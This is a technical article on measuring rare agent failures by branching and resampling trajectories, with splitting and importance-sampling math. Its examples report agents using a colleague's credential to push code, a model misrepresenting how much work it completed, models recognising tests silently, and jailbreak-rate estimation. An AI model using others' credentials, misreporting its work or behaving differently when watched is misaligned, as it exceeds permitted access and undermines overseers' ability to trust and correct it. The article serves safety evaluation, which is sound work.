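# Branching and Resampling from Intermediate States of Agent Trajectories

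## Agent episodes and why whole-run testing misses rare failures

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to complete tasks people give it, for example by running commands, editing files, sending messages or querying databases. Developers mostly test agents by running them on whole tasks many times and counting the failures. This works well for common failures but badly for one that occurs once in ten thousand runs, because nearly all the runs are uneventful and each uses about as much compute as the last. The alternative is to restore a run at an intermediate point, where something consequential is about to happen, and sample many endings from there.

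### A coding agent and a colleague's credential

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to push changes to a shared repository and open a pull request (a proposal that the maintainers merge the changes). The server rejects the agent's credential, but a nearby file contains a valid one that belongs to a named colleague. The agent can stop and tell the user, or it can use the colleague's credential and finish the job under that person's name.

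Lim and Neo (2026) put three coding models into this scenario in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*. The scenario is plausible. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the safety report released with the model in February 2026, describes an internal case in which the model had to make a pull request without being logged in. It searched, found another user's misplaced GitHub access token and used it, aware that the token was someone else's.

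An agent works in a loop. The model receives the text so far and produces reasoning and an action, such as a shell command. A program executes the action and adds the result to the text for the next round. One complete run, from the first instruction to the end, is an *episode*. The ordered record of its messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results is the *trajectory*. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an episode a "trial" and uses "transcript" and "trace" as well as "trajectory".

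If a tester cuts the trajectory just after the server's rejection, the *prefix* is everything before the cut. A *continuation* is what the agent does from there, to the end or to a set limit, and a *branch point* is the place from which a tester samples new continuations. The *judge* is the person, program or model that decides whether a continuation contains the failure. Lim and Neo used a language model as judge and told it to read the prefix for context but score only the continuation, so that misbehaviour in the original session would not count against the model under test.

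### Why the text is not the whole state

The *policy* is the model together with its prompt, tools and sampling settings. It assigns probabilities to next actions based on the prefix, which is all the agent sees. Changing the system prompt changes the policy, even if the model stays the same. What happens next also depends on the condition of the surrounding files, databases and services, which the agent may not have seen. The prefix and those conditions together make up the *state*.

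In symbols, let $h_t$ be the prefix at step $t$ and $e_t$ the condition of the environment, so that the state is $s_t = (h_t, e_t)$. The policy $\pi$ draws an action $a_t$ given $h_t$. The environment then returns a result $o_t$ and moves to $e_{t+1}$. From a given starting state, the probability of a whole course of events is

$$\prod_t \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_t, e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t).$$

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) makes the simplifying assumption that the environment's responses are fixed once the agent has made its tool calls, so only the model's own tokens are random. This seems reasonable in a sealed sandbox, but less so when the agent is interacting with a live service or a human user.

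Suppose two machines have identical trajectories up to the rejected push, but only one has the colleague's credential in the next directory. The agent's next command has the same probabilities on both, yet the misuse can happen only on the machine with the file. Pasting the prefix into a fresh machine restores the conversation but not the file. The text can also be wrong about the world. In an example from Anthropic, an agent ends by saying it has booked a flight, but success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

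For this reason, Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, save the dialogue, the tools' database and the simulated user's internal state in a *snapshot* from which the episode can resume. Lim and Neo had no such snapshot. In their set-up, a second model, the auditor, writes the tool results after the cut without full access to the real codebase, so its output determines whether a colleague's credential exists.

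### Why one prefix has many continuations

Even a perfectly restored state can lead to many different futures. The model picks each token (a word or piece of a word) at random from a probability distribution, and once two runs differ by a single token, every later distribution is conditioned on different text. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports that, for one coding model in one small harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the median position of the first differing token was 5 at the default temperature (the setting that controls randomness) and 56 at temperature 0, which is nominally deterministic. In one pair of temperature-0 runs on the same bug, the first 93 tokens of reasoning matched exactly, but the runs later took different strategies and had opposite outcomes.

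In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of office work across several web applications, one agent's scores on the same task ranged from 0.000 to 0.679, even though the testers reset the software to the same state before each run.

Most tokens that differ between runs are paraphrase, so an early split may not affect the outcome. Nakash and colleagues found that independent runs of the same customer-service task shared an exact common opening of only about 0.5 to 0.6 percent of their tokens, even when the runs stayed similar in meaning. The useful points for branching are where the probability of failure changes, which may come long after the wording has diverged.

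### The price of direct sampling

Let $p$ be the probability that an episode contains the failure. Run $n$ independent episodes, count $k$ failures, and estimate $\hat p = k/n$. The count is binomial, so the standard error of $\hat p$ is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Dividing by $p$ gives the relative standard error:

$$\frac{\mathrm{SE}(\hat p)}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{np}}.$$

When $p$ is small this is roughly one over the square root of the expected number of failures. Ten percent precision therefore takes about a hundred observed failures, however rare the failure is. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, that means about a million episodes. (And "10 percent" is one standard error here; a 95 percent interval still reaches about 20 percent to either side.)

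If $n$ episodes produce no failures, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate $p$ is the value at which that result would have had a 5 percent chance. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives $p \approx -\ln(0.05)/n \approx 3/n$, so a hundred clean episodes are compatible with a failure rate of about 3 percent. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean episodes. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester must also run about 30,000 episodes to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

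In the airline tasks of Nakash and colleagues, the agent produced about 4,069 tokens per episode. A million such episodes would produce about 4 billion tokens and cost between 40,000 and 100,000 US dollars, at the 10 to 25 dollars per million output tokens that they list for frontier models. That would pay for estimating one failure rate for one policy in short customer-service chats, and it excludes the cost of input tokens.

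Actual tests are far smaller. Lim and Neo ran 100 continuations per model in the credential scenario and saw misuse in between 1 and 6 of them, with the most from DeepSeek V4 Pro. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard one for proportions, runs from about 0.2 to 5.4 percent for 1 in 100 and from 2.8 to 12.5 percent for 6 in 100. These intervals overlap, so the ranking of the models on this scenario is suggestive at best. Anthropic's automated audit of Opus 4.6 was much larger, with around 100,000 model queries across about 2,400 investigations, yet Anthropic still writes that it is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures". If the investigations were independent and none had shown a given failure, the 95 percent upper bound on its rate would be about 1 in 800. Even that bound is too optimistic, because the investigations were three repeats each of some 770 scenarios.

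Judge errors add a further problem. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one clean episode in a thousand, which would be very good for a language model. Among a million episodes with a true failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would raise about a thousand false alarms, compared with a hundred real failures. The false alarms would dominate the estimated failure rate, and running more episodes would not fix this.

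### Where the effort goes

The failure probability $p$ is the product of $q$, the probability that an episode reaches the risky decision, and $r$, the probability that the agent then fails. Suppose, as an invented example, that one coding session in 500 reaches a point where the agent's credential is rejected and a colleague's is within reach, and that the agent misuses the colleague's credential in 5 percent of those cases. Then $p = qr$ is 1 in 10,000. Of a million episodes, about 998,000 would be wasted because they never reach the decision. About 2,000 would reach it, and about 100 of those would end in misuse.

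Estimating $r$ with 10 percent relative error takes about 1,900 continuations from the decision, by the same formula as before. The judge's false alarms also matter less, because those continuations would include about 95 real failures and produce about 2 false alarms. Estimating $q$ with the same relative error takes about 50,000 episodes, but these can stop at the decision, and existing logs may supply them. The product of the two estimates has a relative error of about 14 percent. *Splitting*, which copies runs as they reach successive intermediate levels, extends this factoring to more stages.

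"The decision" refers to many different moments at which an agent might find a colleague's credential, with different users, repositories and deadlines. The 5 percent is an average over all of them. Sampling 1,900 continuations from a single moment would give a very precise estimate for that moment but little information about the average.

Whole-run testing also wastes tokens within each episode, though this waste is smaller. Nakash and colleagues point out that full reruns keep regenerating logins and routine diagnostic questions. When they branched instead, exact shared prefixes made up between 35 percent of the tokens (airline tasks) and 58 percent (telecom tasks). If a fraction $f$ of an episode's tokens comes before the branch point, reusing them reduces the tokens generated per episode by a factor of at most $1/(1-f)$, or about 2.4 for the telecom figure. This saving is useful but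 small next to the factor of 500 between the invented session and the moment of temptation, so most of the gain from branching has to come from starting in states that few episodes reach.

### Finding, counting and explaining

Testers branch to find a failure, to estimate how often it occurs in use, or to learn which step caused it. A design that works well for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

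A tester who only wants to find a failure can steer as hard as they like, because one convincing trajectory is enough. Lin and colleagues argue that testers should search the tree of possible trajectories, because a few samples, or one run that always takes the most probable token ("greedy" decoding), will miss the improbable unsafe branches. On tasks where all four of their models had behaved safely under greedy decoding, Llama-3.1 (70B) still averaged only 0.88 on a score where 1 means that every explored trajectory was safe. Their formal definition of the score weights each trajectory by its probability, but in the experiments they report the unweighted share of explored trajectories that were safe. Because their search also favours branches that look dangerous, the result does not mean that 12 percent of the model's ordinary runs are unsafe.

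A rate in use needs starting points that represent use, or else a known correction for the difference. In the Opus 4.6 system card Anthropic kept two measurements apart. One estimated how often problems occurred in a week of user-rated or flagged conversations. The other took recent conversations, also user-rated or flagged, in which two other models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5) had misbehaved, and resampled the response five times each with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The results disagreed about one failure. Opus 4.6 misrepresented how much work it had completed more often than Opus 4.5 in the conversations, and less often in the resampling. Both can be true, because a model may seldom repeat other models' mistakes while making new ones elsewhere. (Even the first measurement covers only conversations that someone had rated or a classifier had flagged, so it isn't a rate for all traffic.)

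Explaining a failure requires comparing points along a trajectory. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) aligns successful and failed runs of web agents wherever they visit the same state, and looks for the decision that first sends a run onto a losing branch. For most agents, 33 to 79 percent of these first wrong steps were opening a wrong item page. Resampling can test such a diagnosis directly. In the credential case, one would sample continuations from just before the agent lists the accounts on the machine, and again from just after. If misuse is rare before that command and common after it, the listing matters; if the rate jumps only after the agent's reasoning proposes switching accounts, the proposal is the problem. This comparison can work on a single episode, even an unrepresentative one.

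### Resampling the agent or changing its surroundings

A tester can leave the state at the branch point unchanged and run the agent from there repeatedly. The share of continuations that fail estimates the probability that this policy fails from this state. The tester can also change what the agent encounters, for example by altering the user's message or a tool result, or by adding a credential. This creates a new state, and the results show what the agent would do if that state occurred. Estimating an overall failure rate from these results also requires knowing how often that state occurs.

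Nakash and colleagues compared full reruns with both kinds of continuation from a branch point, using 12 trajectories per task in every condition. Full reruns produced 13.6 failures per 100,000 agent tokens and exposed failures in 78 tasks on average. Branching at a chosen point and letting the simulated user carry on naturally raised the failure rate to 15.1 but lowered the number of failing tasks to 75. Both figures rose only when a model wrote new user messages chosen to differ from the original; they reached 16.2 and 81. In one example, the simulated user falsely claims to have bought travel insurance. In the original run, the agent finds no record of it and hands the case to a human. In the branch, the user supplies a confirmation number, and the agent cancels the flight even though the record still shows no insurance. This is a real weakness of the agent, but the experiment doesn't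 measure how often customers invent confirmation numbers.

The credential audits are of this second sort, since the auditor writes both the user's messages and the tool results. Lim and Neo found that in several runs the agent never issued a command that would have revealed the colleague's credential. Their 1 to 6 percent rate therefore combines the chance that the agent sees the credential with the chance that it then uses it, and the rate among runs where the agent saw the credential must be higher.

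Altered surroundings can also look artificial, which may lead a model to recognize that it is being tested (*evaluation awareness*). An agent that thinks the colleague's credential is bait may leave it alone, and the measured rate then reflects how the agent behaves when it believes it is being watched. Lim and Neo searched their 900 continuations from this and two other scenarios for any stated suspicion of a test. They found five doubtful cases and no outright assertion. In one doubtful case, the model Kimi K3 remarked that an identifier the auditor had made up looked like a "fake mocked value". This kind of search catches only what a model writes down, and Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

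## Theory of splitting episodes at intermediate levels

Splitting extends the two-factor calculation above to one factor for each recognisable stage on the way to the failure. The tester saves each run that gets past a stage and continues it several times from there, so no single run has to get through every stage by luck.

Herman Kahn and Theodore Harris described splitting in 1951, in *Estimation of Particle Transmission by Random Sampling*, as a way to estimate how often particles cross a shield that stops nearly all of them. For a long time, users mostly placed the stages by hand. Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2018) recount in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that algorithms that place the stages automatically appeared in the 2000s under several names, including adaptive multilevel splitting and subset simulation. They say the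 main advantage of splitting is that it leaves the simulated system unmodified. For agents, this means that a tester only has to save and resume episodes, and doesn't need access to the model's weights.

### From a product to an estimate

Choose levels $1, \dots, m$ such that no episode can reach a level without having reached the one below it, and let level $m$ be the failure itself. Let $p_k$ be the probability that an episode reaches level $k$, given that it has reached level $k-1$. Then

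$$p = p_1\, p_2 \cdots p_m.$$

In the credential case, failure requires four events: a colleague's credential is within the agent's reach, the server rejects the agent's own credential, the agent searches for another way to log in, and it uses the colleague's. If we invent new numbers and give each event a one in ten chance, conditional on those before it, the failure rate is $0.1^4$, or 1 in 10,000.

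In *fixed splitting* the tester decides beforehand how many copies to make at each level. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2018), in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*, analyse the procedure for particles. For episodes it goes like this:

1. Start $N$ episodes from the beginning. Whenever one reaches level 1, stop it and save a snapshot. Let the others run to their end.
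2. Start $R_1$ continuations from each snapshot, each with fresh randomness. Save a snapshot of every continuation that reaches level 2.
3. Go on in the same way, with $R_k$ copies at level $k$, and count the failures $Z$ at the last level.
4. Estimate $\hat p = Z / (N R_1 \cdots R_{m-1})$.

This estimate is *unbiased*, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the whole procedure is exactly $p$. The denominator is the number of complete episodes that the tree of copies represents. (A run that ends before level 1 represents $R_1 \cdots R_{m-1}$ episodes that all ended without the failure.) The model drew every action on each branch, from root to tip, from its ordinary distribution in a faithfully restored state, so each branch is an ordinary episode and fails with probability $p$. The expected number of failures is therefore $p$ times the denominator. Branches with a common trunk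 are correlated, which increases the variance but does not bias the estimate, because expectations add whether or not the terms are independent.

The argument holds even if the levels are badly chosen. Even a noisy monitor can decide when a run has reached a level, provided it uses only what has happened so far. But if an agent fails without triggering an earlier level, the program has to treat that run as having passed all the levels at once. Otherwise the estimate omits such failures.

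Fixed splitting has an unpredictable cost. With too few copies the runs die out before the last level, and with too many they multiply exponentially. Lagnoux and Lezaud's analysis favours levels with equal conditional probabilities and a number of copies equal to the inverse, so ten copies for a one in ten level, but a tester rarely knows these probabilities in advance. *Fixed effort* avoids the problem by running the same number of partial runs, $n$, at every stage:

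1. Run $n$ episodes from the beginning and let $S_1$ be the number that reach level 1.
2. Draw $n$ starting points at random, with repetition, from those $S_1$ snapshots. Run one continuation from each and let $S_2$ be the number that reach level 2.
3. Go on to level $m$ and estimate $\hat p = (S_1/n)(S_2/n)\cdots(S_m/n)$. If no run reaches some level, the estimate is zero.

This product is unbiased too, although its factors depend on one another. Let $f_k(s)$ be the probability that an episode entering level $k$ in state $s$ will end in failure. After stage $k$, consider the forecast

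$$M_k = \frac{S_1}{n}\cdots\frac{S_k}{n} \times \left(\text{average of } f_k \text{ over the } S_k \text{ snapshots}\right).$$

A continuation from snapshot $s$ has probability $f_k(s)$ of reaching level $k+1$ and then failing. The $n$ starting points are chosen at random from the snapshots, so this probability is on average the mean of $f_k$ over the snapshots, and the expected value of $M_{k+1}$, given everything up to stage $k$, is $M_k$. The forecast $M_k$ equals $p$ before the first run and $\hat p$ after the last, so the average of $\hat p$ is $p$. That average includes the zeros from attempts that died out, so a tester who repeats the procedure and discards those attempts will overestimate the rate.

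### What four levels buy

Suppose for now that all runs entering a level are equally likely to fail later. With $n$ partial runs per level, the squared relative error is then approximately

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} \approx \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{n\,p_k}.$$

Each term is the formula for direct sampling applied to a single level. In the credential example with 1,000 partial runs per level, each level has about 100 successes and contributes $0.9/100$. The four terms add up to 0.036, which gives a relative error of about 19 percent. With 4,000 direct episodes, the relative error would be about 158 percent, and there would be a two-in-three chance of observing no failures. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 episodes, roughly 70 times as many, to match the 19 percent.

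The number of levels matters less than one might expect. This is how the same 4,000 partial runs perform when the tester divides them evenly among different numbers of equally hard levels:

| Levels | Chance of passing each | Partial runs per level | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 4,000 | 158% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2,000 | 31% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 1,000 | 19% |
| 8 | 0.32 | 500 | 19% |

A single well-placed cut brings most of the gain, so having only two or three recognisable stages in an agent's task isn't a serious handicap.

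### When entries to a level differ

The serious handicap is the assumption of equal entries. Agent episodes will seldom satisfy it, because sessions that reach the same rejected credential differ in their users and files. Lagnoux and Lezaud drop the assumption and derive the variance of fixed splitting in general. Let $E_k$ be the expected number of runs that enter level $k$, and let $V_k$ be the variance of $f_k$ among those entries, divided by the square of its mean. Their formula, rearranged, is

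$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat p)}{p^2} = \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{1-p_k}{E_k} \;+\; \sum_{k=1}^{m-1}\left(1-\frac{1}{R_k}\right)\frac{V_k}{E_k}.$$

The left-hand sum is the same as in the ideal case, and the right-hand sum is the amount added by unequal entries. Making more copies at level $k$ does not reduce $V_k/E_k$, which falls only with more distinct entries.

In the example, the relative error grows if the tester doesn't check which machines hold a colleague's credential and uses other levels: the server rejects the agent's credential, the agent searches for another, its reasoning settles on using any it finds, and it uses a colleague's. Each level still has a one in ten chance, the last because only one machine in ten has a credential to find. The product is the same and the estimate is still unbiased. But at each of the three intermediate levels, only a tenth of the entries can now lead to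 the failure, so $V_k = 9$. With 1,000 initial runs and ten copies per level, the relative error rises from 19 to 53 percent because nine tenths of the copies run on machines where the failure can't happen. Checking for the credential at the start brings the error back to 19 percent without extra sampling.

### The importance function

In practice levels usually come from a score. An *importance function* $\xi$ assigns a number to every state, and a run reaches level $k$ when its score first reaches a threshold $\ell_k$. The ideal score is the probability of failure from the current state,

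$$\xi^*(s) = P(\text{failure} \mid s),$$

which molecular dynamics, where splitting is a standard tool, knows as the committor function. If runs enter a level with equal values of $\xi^*$, they have equal chances of failing later, so $V_k$ is zero. Only the ranking matters, since any score that puts states in the same order produces the same levels.

Nobody has this function, because its value at the start of the episode is $p$, the number the tester wants to know. Even with it, entries would still differ somewhat, because a single tool call can carry an agent far past a threshold. The ideal score is also specific to one policy, since finding someone else's credential creates no risk if the model never uses other people's credentials. It also depends on the whole state, and the transcript shows only part of that.

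A poor score leaves the estimate unbiased but can still make most estimates too low. Suppose that in the four-level example one in every thousand entries to level 1 accounts for half of the total danger, perhaps because the user has already pasted the colleague's token into the chat, and that the score does not reflect this. About 100 runs enter level 1. Nine times out of ten, none of them is of the dangerous kind, and the estimate is near half the true rate. Otherwise, it is five times the true rate or more. A tester who repeats the procedure three times will probably get three similar answers, all about half the true rate.

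*Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms* (Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues, 2018) discusses this "apparent bias". In some of its numerical experiments, confidence intervals from different importance functions did not overlap when there were too few independent repetitions. The paper turns this problem into a check. Every importance function gives the same answer on average, so a tester can run several, and if their results disagree, there are too few runs. Agreement is weaker evidence, because two importance functions may leave out the same danger.

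### Letting the runs set the levels

Adaptive multilevel splitting sets its thresholds from the scores of the runs, so a tester can use it without knowing in advance how scores are distributed. It runs $n$ episodes to completion and records the highest score each one reached. It then discards the $k$ lowest-scoring runs and replaces each with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor. Each copy is cut where the survivor first passed the best score among the discarded runs, and a new ending is sampled from there. This repeats until the best discarded score reaches the failure threshold. The estimated failure probability is the product of the fractions of runs that survived each round, multiplied by the fraction of final runs that contain the failure. With 100 runs and one discarded per round, each round contributes a factor of 0.99, so getting down to 1 in 10,000 takes about 920 rounds.

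Bréhier and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased for any importance function and any number of runs, even though the same runs set the thresholds and supply the estimate, provided the program handles ties correctly. When several runs share the lowest best score, it has to discard them all and multiply the estimate by the fraction that survived. Such ties can be large with agents. If a language model scores states from 0 to 10, perhaps 30 runs in 100 will share a lowest best score of 3. The program must then discard all 30 and multiply by 0.70; if it discards one and multiplies by 0.99, the guarantee no longer holds. The theorem also requires that new endings come from the real policy and environment and that the score use only the past, so it doesn't cover a score that draws on how the recorded episode ended.

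For the ideal case, the central limit theorem of Bréhier and colleagues gives the relative error for large $n$ as

$$\sqrt{\frac{-\ln p}{n}}.$$

"Ideal" here means that the program can sample exactly from the runs above any threshold and that ties never occur. The number of resampled endings is about $-n \ln p$. For a probability of 1 in 10,000, a budget of 4,000 full and partial runs therefore allows $n \approx 390$ and an error of about 15 percent, a little better than with four fixed levels. The error does not depend on $k$ as long as $k$ is small compared with $n$, so when one episode takes an hour, a tester can replace twenty runs at a time in parallel instead of waiting for 3,600 replacements in sequence.

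### SCARCE: levels in the space of embeddings

Two papers from 2026 apply these ideas to language models, though neither branches an agent's episode. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses subset simulation, the variant for events that have no time course. This method draws a population of samples, keeps the top tenth by score, makes small random changes to those to produce new samples that still score above the threshold, and repeats. Classical versions need an expert to write the score, but SCARCE computes it from *embeddings*, the vectors of numbers with which a neural network represents an input. The score measures how close a sample's vector lies to those of known failures. Wang and colleagues call such a measure a ruler.

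They first estimated how often a handwritten-digit classifier fails when the image is perturbed. Over 100 test images, the reference failure rate was 0.403 percent, based on a million direct samples per image. SCARCE's estimates with its five best learned scores were 0.402 to 0.403 percent, while a conventional subset simulation gave 0.964 percent. The paper reports that SCARCE's error was 400 to 500 times smaller. But failures were not very rare, and SCARCE used 660,000 to 715,000 queries per image. At the average failure rate, direct sampling with as many queries would find more than 2,600 failures, enough for a relative error of about 2 percent. The experiment therefore shows that a learned score can beat a badly calibrated one, but gives little evidence about savings over direct sampling.

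The language-model experiment concerns jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. An attacking model, Qwen2.5-14B, rewrote its prompts over 20 turns against Llama-3.1-8B, and a third model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the replies. The embeddings came from inside this judge. Wang and colleagues assume that a fraction $\eta$ of users are attackers, and take the overall jailbreak rate to be $\eta$ times the rate under attack. For $\eta$ between 0.001 and 0.1, the estimate from their best ruler was within 2.6 percent of the reference on average, although the reference had an uncertainty of about ±28 percent. The jailbreak rate under attack was 5 to 25 percent, so jailbreaks are rare overall only because this rate is multiplied by $\eta$. A tester could count jailbreaks among the attacks and multiply by $\eta$, which is how Wang and colleagues computed the reference.

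The ruler with the smallest error on digits was off by a factor of about 40 on jailbreaks. Another of the five best on digits gave about 0.7 times the reference, and stayed there as the population grew from 20,000 to 500,000 samples. More sampling could not help because SCARCE estimates how often the score passes a threshold, then converts this into a jailbreak rate using the ruler's precision and recall on labelled data. A bad score therefore biases SCARCE's estimate, whereas in episode splitting it only adds variance, because a judge still checks for the failure itself at the end. The conversion also has to match the attack. When Wang and colleagues moved to a different style of jailbreak, the old conversion factor was off by about 42 percent and a refitted one by 3 percent.

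With 95 percent confidence, SCARCE's estimate is at most 20 times the true value, provided that the estimate at each level is not biased upward. SCARCE has no comparable guarantee against underestimates, which would worry a safety tester more.

### Splitting on a token's margin

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) uses adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often a small transformer outputs a particular token on random input. The models have one, two or four layers and always output the token with the highest logit (the raw score from which a model computes probabilities). These outputs have probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. The reference values for these probabilities come from about 4.3 billion random inputs for each input distribution.

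Their importance function is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit, and the event occurs when this difference exceeds zero. They search over the model's last-layer activations rather than over texts, using a population of 2,000 points. At each level, the top 40 percent of points are kept and copied, and a Markov chain spreads the copies out again. At that rate, reaching an event with probability 1 in a billion takes about 23 levels.

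Whether the method is more accurate than older ones depends on how the loss weights errors. Under a loss that treats over- and underestimates about equally, it beat the strongest older method, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, on the one-layer model (17 against 67, lower being better) and the four-layer model (28 against 47), and roughly tied on the two-layer model. Its lead was no longer consistent when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the noisiest reference values. Under a loss that penalizes underestimates heavily, Quadratic Logit Decomposition won at every model size because it tends to overestimate. Quadratic Logit Decomposition is also 300 to 400 times faster.

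The worst errors came from the starting distribution. Splitting is unbiased only for the distribution it samples from, which here is a fitted approximation to real activations. On the hardest inputs, with 12 target tokens, 92 percent of the estimates were too low by a factor of at least 1,000 when the approximation was Gaussian, compared with 8 percent for the heavier-tailed one that Parulekar and Liu chose. Agent tests have the same weakness when they use a simulated user or an invented tool result, because splitting then estimates the failure rate in the simulation, which may differ from the real one.

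SCARCE splits a population of texts at one fixed turn of a conversation, and Parulekar and Liu split a population of activations at one token position. Neither method therefore shows how well splitting works across the time steps of an episode. Parulekar and Liu name events that unfold over a whole trajectory as future work.

### Failures without an approach

Splitting needs intermediate states that runs visit much more often than the failure and that every failing run must pass through. Lagnoux and Lezaud call these states gateways, and some failures don't have any. Suppose an agent clearing out a directory types the wrong path once in 10,000 times, and nothing in the episode makes this more or less likely. The probability of failure then stays constant until the command, when it jumps to one if the path is wrong. All the states before the command are equally dangerous, so no score can rank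 them, and a copy made from any of them still has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing.

If only one session in 500 involves clearing out a directory, splitting still removes that factor of 500 from the sampling effort. But from the clean-up onwards, the tester needs about a million continuations for 10 percent precision, the same number as direct sampling from that point. In general, splitting can't make the problem easier than sampling its least probable single step.

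What counts as a single step depends partly on how finely the episode is divided. An agent writes a command token by token, often after some reasoning, so a tester who can resume the model mid-text may find an intermediate level there, such as the first sentence that mentions the wrong directory. But if the improbable choice is a single token, there is no intermediate state to branch from. The tester then has to make that token more probable and correct for the change with likelihood-ratio weights.

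## Importance weights for branched and altered episodes

In importance sampling, the tester samples episodes from an altered policy and multiplies each result by a weight that corrects for the change. This works only if the tester knows how probable each altered choice was before and after the change, and if the weights don't vary too much between episodes.

### The weight of an episode

Let $\tilde\pi$ be the altered policy, which might be the same model with a different system prompt or modified parameters. The weight of an episode is its probability under the original policy $\pi$ divided by its probability under $\tilde\pi$:

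$$w = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t, e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)}{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,P(o_t, e_{t+1} \mid e_t, a_t)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}{\tilde\pi(a_t \mid h_t)}.$$

The environment responds to a given action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its terms cancel. A tester therefore doesn't need to know how often servers reject credentials. With $F_i = 1$ for an episode that contains the failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ altered episodes is

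$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i F_i.$$

On average, an episode $x$ contributes $\tilde\pi(x) \cdot \frac{\pi(x)}{\tilde\pi(x)} F(x) = \pi(x) F(x)$, where $\pi(x)$ and $\tilde\pi(x)$ are its probabilities under the two policies. Summing over all episodes gives $p$, so the estimate is unbiased as long as $\tilde\pi$ can produce every failing episode that $\pi$ can. Sampling settings that cut off improbable tokens may violate this condition.

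An action is a string of tokens, including any reasoning before the command, so each factor in the weight is a product over tokens. If the alteration is a new system prompt, the tester computes the numerator by replacing it with the original prompt and finding the probability of the same text. The weight requires the probability of every sampled token under both policies, so a tester who cannot see the model's reasoning cannot compute it.

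Splitting changes only how often runs start from a given state, so every factor in this product is one and the only correction is to divide each copy's weight by the number of copies. Cérou and Guyader (2014), in *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, compare splitting with importance sampling and warn that importance sampling can do worse than direct sampling when there are two or more most likely paths to a rare event. If an alteration is designed around one of these paths, runs that follow the others can be rare but have enormous weights.

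### Continuations, forced actions and edited messages

If a tester runs $K$ unaltered continuations from a state that an ordinary episode reached, each continuation gets weight $1/K$, so together they count as much as the one ending they replace. If the tester chose the branch point without looking at how the episode ended, they can also include the original ending and give each of the $K+1$ endings weight $1/(K+1)$.

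A tester can also write the agent's next action and let the agent continue from there. Suppose the tester inserts a command that lists the accounts on the machine after the rejected push. The altered probability of this action is one, so the weight is its original probability, $\pi(a^* \mid h)$. If the agent would have issued the command 2 percent of the time, and 15 percent of the forced continuations end in misuse of a colleague's credential, the command contributes 0.3 percent to the failure rate from this state. Estimating the failures that follow the agent's other actions, which it takes the remaining 98 percent of the time, requires separate continuations.

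The 2 percent is the combined probability of all the ways the agent might list accounts. The agent can use many different commands, after many different lines of reasoning, so the probability of any one exact text is tiny. The tester usually has to estimate the combined probability by sampling the next action a few hundred times from the branch point and counting how often the agent lists accounts. The forced text should then be one of the samples that lists accounts, because a handwritten command without the agent's usual reasoning may lead to different behaviour afterwards.

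Editing a user message changes the environment, so the message's term no longer cancels. Computing the weight then requires the probability that a real user would have written the edited message at that point. Nobody knows this probability for a message like the invented confirmation number in the airline example of Nakash and colleagues, though logs may give a rough estimate for a broad class of messages. If a language model plays the user and the tester has its token probabilities, the weight can be computed, but the resulting rate applies to simulated users.

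### A worked example

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 ordinary episodes and 50 of them reach a risky state, such as a rejected credential with a colleague's within reach. The tester runs 20 continuations from each of the 50 and finds 40 failures in the 1,000 continuations. The failure rate given the risky state is 4 percent. Each continuation represents one twentieth of one episode in a thousand, so the contribution to the overall rate is

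$$\frac{40}{1{,}000 \times 20} = 0.05 \times 0.04 = 0.2\%.$$

Ignoring the weights and dividing the 40 failures by all 1,950 runs (950 episodes that never reached the state plus 1,000 continuations) would give a failure rate of 2 percent, which is ten times too high.

The overall rate also includes failures in episodes that never reach the state. If the tester judged the other 950 and found none, the 95 percent upper bound on such failures is about 0.3 percent of all episodes. The total could then be roughly 0.2 to 0.5 percent, before allowing for error in the 0.2. One failure among the 950 would add 0.1 percentage points, as much as 20 failures among the continuations. A false alarm by the judge would add just as much, so any failure the judge reports outside the risky state is worth checking by hand.

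### Continuations from one prefix are not independent

The 20 continuations from one prefix share a user and a repository, so their outcomes are correlated. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between any two of them, and let $r$ be the average failure rate from the risky state. Each outcome has variance $r(1-r)$, and each pair from the same prefix has covariance $\rho\, r(1-r)$. Adding up the $K$ variances and $K(K-1)$ covariances for each of $m$ prefixes gives

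$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r) = \frac{r(1-r)}{mK}\,\bigl[1 + (K-1)\rho\bigr].$$

Survey statisticians call the factor in brackets the *design effect*. With $K = 20$ and $\rho = 0.3$ it is 6.7, so the 1,000 continuations give about as much information as 149 independent ones. Treating all 1,000 as independent gives a Wilson interval of 3.0 to 5.4 percent, while using an effective sample size of 149 widens it to 1.8 to 8.5 percent.

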